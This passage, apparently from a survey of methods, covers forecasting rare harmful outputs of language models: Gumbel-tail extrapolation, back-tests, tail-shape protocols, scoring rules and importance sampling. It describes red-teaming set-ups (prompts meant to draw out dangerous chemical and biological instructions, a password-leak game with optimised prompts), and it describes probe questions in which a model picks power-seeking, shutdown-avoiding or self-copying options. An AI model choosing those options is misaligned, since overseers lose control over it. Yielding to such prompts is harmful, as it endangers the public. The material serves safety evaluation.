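To illustrate the calculation with two points, suppose that among 1,000 inputs the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.0001 and the highest is 0.01. About one input in 100 exceeds the tenth-highest value, and about one in 1,000 exceeds the highest. Between these two points, the number of inputs grows tenfold and −log p halves, from 9.21 to 4.61. Each halving of −log p adds log 2, or 0.69, to ψ. A straight line through the two points therefore halves −log p again with every further tenfold increase in the number of inputs.

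| Inputs | −log p | Score ψ | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the tenth-highest value) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (from the highest value) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.30 | −0.83 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.15 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The line through the two points has a = −3.32 and b = −11.98. With these values, the formula with log n + b gives the observed 0.01 for 1,000 inputs and 0.56 for 1,000,000. The printed version would give 0.997 for 1,000 inputs, about a hundred times the observed value, so its minus sign must be a typo.

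A test with one output per prompt would almost certainly have missed this risk. If the ten highest probabilities all lie on the line, they add up to about 0.018, so sampling one output from each of those prompts would produce only harmless outputs 98% of the time. Yet the worst of 1,000,000 prompts is forecast to produce the behaviour in more than half of its outputs.

The line also gives the other two measures of risk. To estimate the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator finds the number of inputs at which the forecast reaches 0.5. That number is about 540,000 here, so roughly two prompts in the deployment of 1,000,000 should exceed the threshold. To estimate the aggregate risk, the evaluator simulates a deployment by randomly drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results for ordinary prompts and from the extended line for prompts rarer than 1 in m. In this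 example, the riskiest 1,000 of the 1,000,000 prompts would produce about 45 bad outputs on average if each received one answer, so the aggregate risk is practically 100%.

These figures all depend heavily on a few scores. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.001 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 1,000,000 inputs would have been 0.05 instead of 0.56. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, and Jones and colleagues list it among the method's weaknesses. The highest of 1,000 scores is an unreliable estimate of the score that one input in 1,000 exceeds. In 90% of samples, the fraction of all inputs that would exceed that highest score is between 1 in 19,500 and 1 in 334.

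### Why the line might be straight

The method is named after the Gumbel family, the extreme value limit with a tail shape parameter ξ of zero. Such a tail is roughly exponential, so log survival is roughly a straight line, and the forecast is the same as the earlier threshold formula with ξ = 0.

A distribution can belong to the Gumbel family without its log survival being a straight line over the range that matters. The normal distribution belongs to the family, for example, but its log survival curves downwards throughout. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore make the stricter assumption that log survival stays nearly linear in the score, up to the highest scores expected at the scale of the deployment. They also assume that the test includes the kinds of input that will have the highest scores in deployment. They report some cases in which the forecasts were badly wrong.

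Jones and colleagues explain why ψ in particular might have such a tail by analogy with the training of language models. A model's average −log p on held-out text, the usual measure of its error, falls roughly as a power of the amount of computation used in training. They suggest that drawing more prompts and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for that prompt might fall as a power of the number of prompts, n. In the worked example it is proportional to n^(−0.30). The analogy doesn't rule out a departure from the power law at larger n, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts have been.

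### Forecasts of harmful instructions

The main experiments concerned requests for help with 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a particular piece of information, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They discarded prompts that already contained the answer's key word. They then computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence under Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

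To check the forecasts, they randomly divided the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, without overlap. They fitted the line to each evaluation set and compared the forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. To test whether the ten highest scores predict the worst case better than the overall distribution does, they used a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the ψ scores in the evaluation set, equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −log p, and calculated its expected maximum.

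The forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, although their description of the experiments does not list 900 as an evaluation size. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts, whose underestimates tended to be larger.

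| Quantity | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude (50-fold) | 2.4 (250-fold) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6-fold) | 3.7 (4,500-fold) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20-fold) | 2.5 (330-fold) |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72% of forecasts were within one, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three on average. How much these errors matter depends on the size of the true probabilities, which ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude in this experiment. A developer can safely confuse 10^−20 with 10^−23 but not 0.001 with 1. The average absolute error was below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because most of the probabilities were themselves tiny.

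Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error in worst-query risk from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The log-normal error hardly changed, from 2.4 to 2.3. A larger sample places the top ten scores further into the tail, where the straight line is more plausible, while the log-normal fit still depends mostly on ordinary prompts. The error did not grow much with the size of the deployment, at least up to 90,000 prompts. The evidence is weaker for the largest deployments, because 100,000 prompts allow only one split when the deployment set has 50,000 or more.

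According to Schwarzer and Niekum, part of the method's tendency to overestimate comes from step 3, which treats the highest of 1,000 scores as ten times as rare as the tenth highest. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, it is about 17 times as rare. The fitted line therefore understates how many more inputs it takes to get from the tenth-highest score to the highest, so its forecasts rise too fast as the number of inputs grows. A developer deciding whether to release a model would prefer overestimates to underestimates, but forecasts that are usually too high can lead to needless restrictions.

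For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word alone, given the earlier words of the harmful sentence, because the probability of the full sentence was usually too small to reach the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.9. This corresponds to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance and made forecasts only where the share of prompts above the threshold was less than 1 in m, so that a typical evaluation set would contain none. Averaging the forecasts over many evaluation sets reduced the error from about 6-fold to 2.4-fold. A developer with only one evaluation set should expect the larger error.

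The log-normal method was much worse on this measure because a modest error in the forecast quantiles becomes a large error in frequency. In the worked example, it takes ten times as many prompts to raise the highest probability from 0.32 to 0.56, so an evaluator who confused the two would misjudge the frequency by a factor of ten.

The aggregate-risk experiment used evaluation sets of 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 500,000. Only 100,000 prompts existed for each substance, so the larger deployments reused them. These deployments contained no prompt worse than the worst of the original 100,000, so they did not test the tail beyond it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the reuse slightly understates the true aggregate risk.

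### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained the key word. Jones and colleagues used 10,000 prompts per setting and sampled 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each prompt, or 500 in settings where fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour. They needed the extra outputs because a prompt that never produces the behaviour in the sample has an estimated p of zero, which has no finite score. For the same reason, the method can't be used on the running example as it stands, because each prompt has only one output, which is harmless, so every estimate is zero.

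Evaluation sets again had 100 to 1,000 prompts, but deployment sets had only 1,000 to 10,000. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. Assuming deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set gave an average error of 0.47, or about threefold. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast exceeded 0.5 three times out of four. This hit rate does not measure how often the method gives false alarms.

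The errors are smaller than in the main experiment partly because the task was easier. With 100 outputs per prompt, every nonzero estimate is between 0.01 and 1, so the errors cannot span many orders of magnitude. The estimates are also noisy, which inflates the highest one. If each of 1,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 0.005, the highest estimate from 100 outputs each would most likely be 0.04. The deployment values came from the same kind of sampling and had the same bias, so a close match between forecast and measurement would not reveal it.

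The method also did well on behaviour that no attacker was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job. The prompts covered 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. Under each prompt, the same model answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. There were 107 questions in all. The input is the system prompt, and the elicitation probability is the chance of choosing the misaligned option.

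The Gumbel-tail method's average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, in the cases of most practical interest, where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned option the more likely one. The two methods had similar errors on a measure that combined the answers to ten questions. For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel-tail method's average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were synthetic and that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

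They also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack prompts, an expensive one or a cheaper one that could write 10 to 100 times as many for the same money. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further, which matters here because the cheaper model's forecast always covers more prompts.

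### How far the results reach

In all of these experiments, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two. Their attackers also did not adapt to the model's answers. They suggest building evaluation sets from past use or a small trial release, and refitting the line during deployment as new scores arrive, which would also give some warning if the prompts changed. Even when the source stays the same, the forecast may depend as much on the prompts as on the model. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the pattern may mainly reflect how harmfulness varies across the prompts in a dataset, not how a model's outputs vary in one situation. In the main experiments, one model wrote all the prompts about a given substance from a single instruction, and a different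 instruction could have produced a different line.

The longest extrapolation of worst-query risk was from 100 prompts to 90,000, a factor of 900. From evaluation sets of 1,000 prompts, the longest was a factor of 90, so the worked example's forecast for 1,000,000 prompts extrapolates further than the experiments tested. On a logarithmic plot, the distance from 1,000 to 1,000,000,000 is about three times the distance from 1,000 to 90,000, although Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on such a plot. The forecast would require the line to stay straight through a range where nobody has measured a score.

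The method gives a single number without an uncertainty interval. Jones and colleagues propose that future work add one and test whether a Gumbel tail fits and whether the evaluation set reaches far enough into the tail. Until then, users can take the published errors as a rough margin. For harmful instructions with 1,000 evaluation prompts, those errors make a forecast of 0.001 compatible with a true value of 0.02. But the errors come from models released in 2024 and from prompts written to a common pattern, so they may be too small for other models and uses.

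### Forecasts for unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues object that the probability of one fixed sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of any harmful answer. They used importance sampling to estimate the latter directly for 309 harmful requests, each of which they had reworded in 25 ways. To test whether estimates for some rewordings could predict the worst case among the others, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. They then used the evaluation set to calculate the chance that at least one of n deployment queries exceeds a given elicitation probability. The calculated chances closely matched those in the deployment set.

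The match is weaker evidence about new requests than it seems. The paper's description suggests that each rewording was assigned separately to the evaluation or deployment set. If so, the evaluation set would contain rewordings of almost every request in the deployment set. The chance that all 25 rewordings of one request fell into the deployment set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500, so there is a 96% chance that this happened to none of the 309 requests. To test forecasts for new requests, an evaluator would have to keep all the rewordings of a request in the same set.

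The test also involves almost no extrapolation. The deployment set had about 5,400 queries, only 2.3 times as many as the evaluation set, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments up to 900 times as large. Angell and colleagues estimated the distribution by counting, without fitting a tail, and state that their analysis does not rely on the extreme value limits. Their forecast therefore gives zero probability to any value above the highest in the evaluation set. With a random split, about 2.3 deployment queries would exceed that value on average, and the worst of all 7,725 queries had a 70% chance of being in the deployment set.

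The forecast and the deployment values both came from importance sampling, so the match is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. Angell and colleagues checked their accuracy separately by comparing them with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. They suggest using such estimates as inputs to the Gumbel-tail method, which would combine a broader definition of harm with a forecast beyond the highest observation, but they did not try this combination in their own test.

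## Checking whether an extrapolation can be trusted

An evaluator can't check a forecast for 1,000,000 prompts before the deployment, but can learn how such forecasts go wrong and look for warning signs in the test data. For the Gumbel-tail method, which extends a straight line through the highest risk scores, Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ ranking noise + curvature error − gap from missing inputs

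### Three sources of error

Ranking noise arises because the method assigns a fixed rarity to each rank, and it occurs even if the tail is perfectly straight. Relative to the slope of the tail, the noise has the same distribution for every model, so its size can be calculated in advance. It usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail is straight and the line is fitted to the top ten of 1,000 scores, the average forecast for 1,000,000 prompts equals the expected worst score among about 9.6 million prompts.

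An evaluator can remove this bias by changing the assigned rarities or reading the line at a slightly less extreme point. The random scatter is harder to reduce. For 44 test inputs and 891 deployment inputs, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a root-mean-square error as large as the effect of a 25-fold change in deployment size. No method that uses only the ten highest scores and works the same way in any units could reduce this error below the effect of about a tenfold change.

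A straight-line forecast will be too high if scores rise more and more slowly as inputs become rarer, as in a normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster and faster, as in a Pareto distribution. This curvature depends on the model and the score, so a correction that works for one model may be wrong for another.

The forecast is also too low when the deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test missed. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, prompts optimised by a search algorithm made up 0.32% of the population. A random sample of 44 contains no such prompt with probability 0.9968^44, or about 87%, and the line is then fitted only to milder prompts. A sample of 891 includes at least one optimised prompt about 94% of the time.

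In the running example, a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 1,000 causes a different problem. The test has a 37% chance of including none, a 37% chance of including one and a 26% chance of including more, and the fitted line can vary greatly depending on how many it includes. A more flexible curve can reduce the error from curvature, but no curve can provide information about inputs that are missing from the test.

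### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply begins with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they drew 44 prompts, forecast the highest probability in a larger set, and repeated this 200 times at each of several deployment sizes.

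For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, so these figures overstate the typical error. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

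These results are much worse than those of Jones and colleagues on harmful instructions, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Jones and colleagues | Schwarzer and Niekum |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | One model, with one instruction per substance | Many ChatGPT users |
| Risk score based on | Probability of one fixed harmful sentence | Probability that the reply begins with an offensive word |
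| Prompts in the test | 100 to 1,000 | 44 |
| Share of test scores used for the line | 1% to 10% | 23% |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | At least half, at each model's worst deployment size |

The comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Prompts from many users probably include more kinds of rare prompts, which would make forecasts too low. The small sample could also be responsible, because the top 23% of scores includes many that aren't extreme.

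Another analysis of WildChat, by Schwarzer and Niekum, suggests that sample size affects whether forecasts are too high or too low. They used a similar offensive-word score for Qwen3-0.6B and kept the deployment set ten times as large as the test set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and clearly too high with 25,000. They examined five scores in all, including reply length and toxicity, and with 5,000 test prompts the average forecast was too high for four of them.

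They suspect that some of these scores approach an upper limit, so the highest deployment scores level off while the line keeps rising. Their checks did not confirm this for every score. Since the direction of the error changed with both the score and the sample size, an evaluator can't rely on the method to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it.

### Requirements for a claim about tail shape

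An evaluator might want to claim that one model has a heavier tail than another, or that its tail is light enough to justify a straight line. Both claims concern the tail shape parameter ξ. Zhou proposes a protocol for comparing ξ between two models, with the rules fixed before the main test. To report a difference, an evaluator must meet all of these requirements:

1. The models have nearly equal mean scores and nearly equal averages over the worst tenth of their scores.
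2. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
3. A standard test of fit, the Anderson–Darling test, doesn't reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
4. Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points in either direction.
5. The 95% intervals for the two values of ξ do not overlap, and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

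The number of scores needed depends on the smallest difference, Δ, that the evaluator wants to detect. For two models with similar ξ, Zhou derives

scores above the threshold, per model ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If ξ is near 0 and Δ is 0.10, each model needs about 1,570 scores above the threshold. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, that takes about 31,400 prompts per model. Halving Δ quadruples both numbers.

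Even this is a minimum, because requirement 5 is stricter than the statistical test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 scores per model, a true difference of 0.10 met requirement 5 less than half the time, and one of 0.15 met it 90% of the time.

The formula helps explain why the difference of 0.28 in Zhou's pilot almost vanished in the larger sample. The pilot had only 100 scores above each threshold, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. The pilot data passed the test of fit, which shows that the scores are compatible with a generalised Pareto distribution, but not that they determine ξ precisely.

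The test of fit was more useful for the toxicity scores with an upper limit of 1, whose heavy tails were an artefact of that limit. It rejected the fit for three of the four models at the 95% threshold. After the scores were converted to log-odds, all four models passed at the 99% threshold.

Requirement 4 guards against a lucky choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the log-odds scale at five thresholds, from the 95% to the 99% quantile. At the 97% quantile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and met every requirement except the fourth. No pair met all of those requirements at any other threshold. Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 at nearby thresholds, and its standard deviation over a wider range of thresholds was 0.168, larger than the apparent difference between the models.

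No pair met all five requirements, but this is weak evidence that the tails have the same shape. Only one pair had similar enough averages to be compared, and the final comparison used the 99% threshold, which leaves about 300 scores per model, below the protocol's minimum of 500. Zhou also gives no example from real data in which the protocol accepts a difference, so the evidence that it can detect real differences comes only from simulations.

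An evaluator forecasting for a single model needs to know how much an error in ξ would change the forecast. In the earlier example with 50 scores above the threshold, the one-in-a-million score was 10.8 above the threshold if ξ was 0. Across the 95% range for ξ estimated from those 50 scores, the forecast varies from 3.4 to 69 above the threshold. With 1,570 scores, it varies from 8.4 to 14.3. Both ranges assume that the evaluator knows β exactly and that the tail keeps the same shape up to the one-in-a-million score.

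### Forecasting hidden data

The most direct check is a back-test, in which the evaluator holds out part of the data and forecasts it from the rest. An evaluator with 1,000 scored prompts can fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest score among the other 900, and compare the forecast with the actual value. After repeating this for other behaviours and sources of prompts, the evaluator should report how often the forecasts were too low and by how much, because the average error can be small even when a few forecasts are dangerously low.

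Repeated splits of one dataset are not independent tests. The highest of the 1,000 scores is among the hidden 900 in 90% of random splits, so most splits compare the forecast with the same value. Even if 20 independent back-tests produced no underestimates, the forecasts could still be too low up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence.

A random split also gives both parts the same mix of prompts, so it doesn't test how well the forecast works when the sample is missing a kind of prompt. The evaluator can test this by holding out every prompt from one template, language or type of attack. This only measures the effect of missing a known kind of prompt, and the effect of missing an unknown kind could be worse.

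The evaluator should also compare the method with a trivial forecast. In a harder version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the worst prompt in a set almost always made some models reveal the password. For those models, always forecasting a highest leak probability of 1 produced a tiny error but gave no information about differences in risk. For another model in the same experiment, the same forecast was wrong by about 14 orders of magnitude.

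Changing the number of points used to fit the line can reveal curvature. Schwarzer and Niekum increased it from 10 to 500 for two WildChat scores. For reply length, the average error went from positive to negative, roughly as expected from ranking noise alone. For a score that measured how improbable each reply was under Qwen3-0.6B, the error grew about sixfold, which they attribute to curvature. An evaluator can't measure these errors for a future deployment, but can check whether the forecast changes with the number of points.

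Comparing different tail families shows how much of the forecast depends on the assumed shape. In the earlier worked example, the line passed through an elicitation probability of 0.0001 for the worst of 100 prompts and 0.01 for the worst of 1,000. Other curves for the score ψ also pass exactly through these two points.

| Assumed tail of ψ | Forecast for 10,000 prompts | Forecast for 1,000,000 prompts |
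|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.2) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Normal | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Straight line (ξ = 0) | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.98 |

It would be hard to choose between these tails with a back-test on 10,000 prompts, because the four forecasts differ by only about fourfold, and ranking noise alone can cause errors of that size. At 1,000,000 prompts, the forecasts range from a reply that is usually safe to one that is almost always harmful. The evaluator should report the whole range unless separate evidence supports one shape. If the families agree, the forecast is less sensitive to curvature, but missing inputs can still make it too low.

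### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a common way to attach an interval to an estimate. The analyst draws many new samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, and records how much the estimate varies. This works well for a mean, but not for a maximum. A resample of n scores includes the highest observed score with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n

which is about 63% for any large n. In 63% of resamples, the maximum is therefore exactly the observed maximum, and in the rest it is lower. Genuinely new samples from a continuous population would almost never repeat the old maximum, and half of them would exceed it. The bootstrap never produces a higher value, so its interval for the maximum stops at the highest score already seen.

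Bootstrapping a fitted line has the related problem that the spread across resamples can give a false impression of precision. The line can extend past the observed maximum, but the resamples reuse the same few top scores, and none contains a kind of input that was missing from the original sample.

An evaluator can simulate new samples from the fitted tail, which can include scores above the observed maximum, then refit the line to each sample and record the spread of the forecasts. If the fitted tail is right, this spread reflects the ranking noise. It doesn't account for the tail having a different shape or the test missing a dangerous kind of input. To examine those possibilities, the evaluator needs to check the forecasts against held-out data and compare them with forecasts from tails with other shapes.

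### Scoring forecasts of rare probabilities

Back-tests need a measure of error, and the choice of measure can decide which method looks best. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000,000. Under squared error, a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of 3 in 1,000,000, even though zero is the more dangerous mistake. Comparing logarithms measures errors as ratios, so they count equally at every scale, but the error is infinite for a forecast of zero, which simple sampling often produces.

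Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of penalties for this purpose. If q is the true probability and p is the forecast, the penalty is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The number α sets how heavily forecasts that are too low are penalized relative to those that are too high, and the small positive number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. Multiplying each penalty by q^(α−2) allows comparison between events of different rarity. The table shows the result when ε is zero.

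| α | Forecast ten times too high | Forecast ten times too low | Forecast of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Infinite |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite |

At α = 1.5, a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate receive the same penalty. An evaluator more worried about missed dangers than false alarms would choose a higher α. If α is 2 and ε is one-thousandth of the true probability, a forecast of zero receives a penalty of about 993, which is severe but still allows the method to be compared with others.

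The unweighted penalty B is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their honest expectation. Suppose a forecaster thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Reporting the average, about 5 in 100,000, minimises the expected B for every α. If the penalty were the squared error in logarithms, the forecaster would minimise it in expectation by reporting 1 in 100,000.

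Parulekar and Liu argue that their weights preserve the incentive for honesty, because the weighted penalty is still lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. This argument doesn't fully cover a forecaster who is unsure of the true probability, since the weights depend on that probability. In the same example with α = 1.5, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 has the lowest expected weighted penalty. The problem disappears at α = 2, where every weight is 1.

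In experiments with small language models, the best method depended on the penalty. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, while a less biased method often did best when both errors were penalized similarly. An evaluator should therefore choose the penalty's α before comparing methods. Calculating the penalty also requires knowing the true probability, so evaluators can use it to rank methods in a back-test but not to assess a forecast for a deployment that hasn't happened.

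### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight-line forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the highest test scores, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They draw a new split each time because a model trained on a fixed split learned to fit those particular inputs.

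A model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this in the password game, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score. An alternative, minimal-change training, lets scores that have fallen return towards their original values and limits changes in the spread of scores.

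| Setting | Test inputs | Deployment inputs | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password game | 44 | 891 | About 60-fold |
| Grid navigation with rare traps | 96 | 1,920 | 14-fold |
| Toxic WildChat prompts, minimal-change training | 250 | 2,050 | 3.2-fold |

In the password game, the new method cut the typical error in the leak probability from almost 60-fold to less than twofold. Ordinary training to reduce leaks cut the squared error less than sixfold, even when the forecast was corrected afterwards. The new method's advantage was smaller in the navigation task, where training the agent to perform better reduced the squared error 15-fold. With a correction added to each, the new method reduced it 52-fold and ordinary training 26-fold.

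The first two settings were built so that the test would usually miss a rare, dangerous kind of input. The WildChat prompts came from real users, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts not used in training. A 3.2-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, about 1.8 times smaller. In a separate WildChat experiment with 44 test prompts, correcting the forecast without changing the model reduced the squared error by factors of 1.4 to 4.3. Schwarzer and Niekum did not compare that correction with minimal-change training on the same groups of prompts, so the benefit of changing the model is less clear for natural prompts than for the constructed tasks.

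A more serious objection is that training a model on a risk score can make the score an unreliable measure of safety. In Schwarzer and Niekum's first runs on WildChat, the squared error fell by average factors of about 5 to 330, depending on the model's size, but the models stopped working properly. The three they examined gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most replies were just asterisks. The risk score depended only on whether a reply began with an offensive word, so these models appeared very safe. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence for the method. In the later minimal-change runs, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

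Training could also teach a model to leak the password later in its reply, where a score based on the first token would miss it. To check this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from 4-billion-parameter models before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained models never revealed it. This is good evidence that training did not teach these models to leak the password later, although the check covered only replies of up to 64 tokens in an artificial game.

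The method also needs risk scores for sets of training inputs as large as the simulated deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum expect it to be most useful when a developer needs repeated forecasts from small tests of new inputs. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested them only on new inputs of the kinds used in training. If a dangerous kind of input is missing from both the training sets and the test, the forecast can still be far too low.

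## Sampling aimed at the rare outputs

An evaluator can extrapolate the rate of unseen failures from milder results. The evaluator can instead make failures more common during the test, by sampling from an altered distribution or exploring the cases closest to failure, and then correct the estimate for the change.

### What plain sampling costs

If an output fails with probability p, the failure rate among n independent outputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

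relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, this is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about ten million outputs at p = 0.00001. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) suggest about a million outputs for a probability of this size. A sample that large would contain about ten failures, for a relative error of 32%. With the 1,000 outputs of the running example, the relative error would be 1,000%.

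### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws outputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each output a weight to undo the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, q(x) the probability that an altered model produces it, and h(x) a label that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n outputs from the altered model,

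estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The altered model produces x with probability q(x), and x contributes h(x)p(x)/q(x) when it appears. Multiplying the two cancels q(x), so the average contribution of x is h(x)p(x). Summing this over all outputs gives the original model's failure probability, so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every failure the original model can produce.

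Suppose a model can fail on a certain prompt by giving answer A (probability 1 in a million) or answer B (9 in a million). The true failure probability is then 10 in a million, or 0.00001. The table shows what an evaluator would find by sampling 1,000 outputs from each of three altered models.

| Altered model's chance of A | Altered model's chance of B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Estimated failure probability |
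|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | About 0.00001, with a relative error of 6% |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.000005 | 0.09 | About 0.000001 in 90% of tests, usually about 0.000091 in the rest |
| 20% | 0 | 0.000005 | None | About 0.000001 in every test |

Plain sampling would need about 25 million outputs to match the precision of the altered model that often gives both answers. When an altered model gives B only 0.01% of the time, the estimate is still correct on average, because a few large overestimates balance many underestimates. But nine evaluators in ten would get an estimate ten times too low, and nothing in their data would reveal the error. They would see about 200 copies of A with identical weights and calculate a relative error of about 6%. If the altered model never produces B, the estimate stays ten times too low however many outputs the evaluator draws.

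The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single output would give its exact value. Evaluators usually cannot sample from this distribution, so they look for an altered model that comes close to it.

### Harmful answers from altered models

Angell and colleagues altered five open models so that harmful answers became common. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but also more answers that the original model would hardly ever give. They therefore used a tenth of their requests to choose the settings for each model, then used that altered version of the model for all the requests.

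One of those settings mixes the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, so every answer the original model can give remains possible. This guarantee is weak for long answers. With an equal mix, a particular 100-token answer could still be up to 2^100 times less likely than under the original model.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than plain sampling. Angell and colleagues report that it can estimate probabilities of about 0.0001 from 500 outputs, where plain sampling would find no failures 95% of the time. It also worked for estimating how often models flatter users or invent facts when answering harmless but leading questions. For these behaviours, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

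For each harmful request, they checked the estimate by comparing 1,000 outputs from the altered model with 10,000 from the original. Most of the estimates agreed. But they left out requests for which the 10,000 outputs from the original contained no harmful answer, so the comparison hardly tests the rarest failures. Leaving these requests out can also make good estimates look too low. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 outputs contain one only about 10% of the time, and when they do, the measured rate is at least ten times too high.

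Some of the published estimates are far too small for this check to test. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which is almost certainly too low for a model that samples its outputs.

Importance sampling doesn't correct the mistakes of the automated judge, which bias its estimates in the same way as those from plain sampling.

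### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If t₁ to t₅ are rising thresholds for a risk score, then

P(score > t₅) = P(score > t₁) × P(score > t₂, given score > t₁) × … × P(score > t₅, given score > t₄)

Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of 0.00001. The milestone method for agents also multiplies the probabilities of stages, but its stages are completed steps instead of thresholds.

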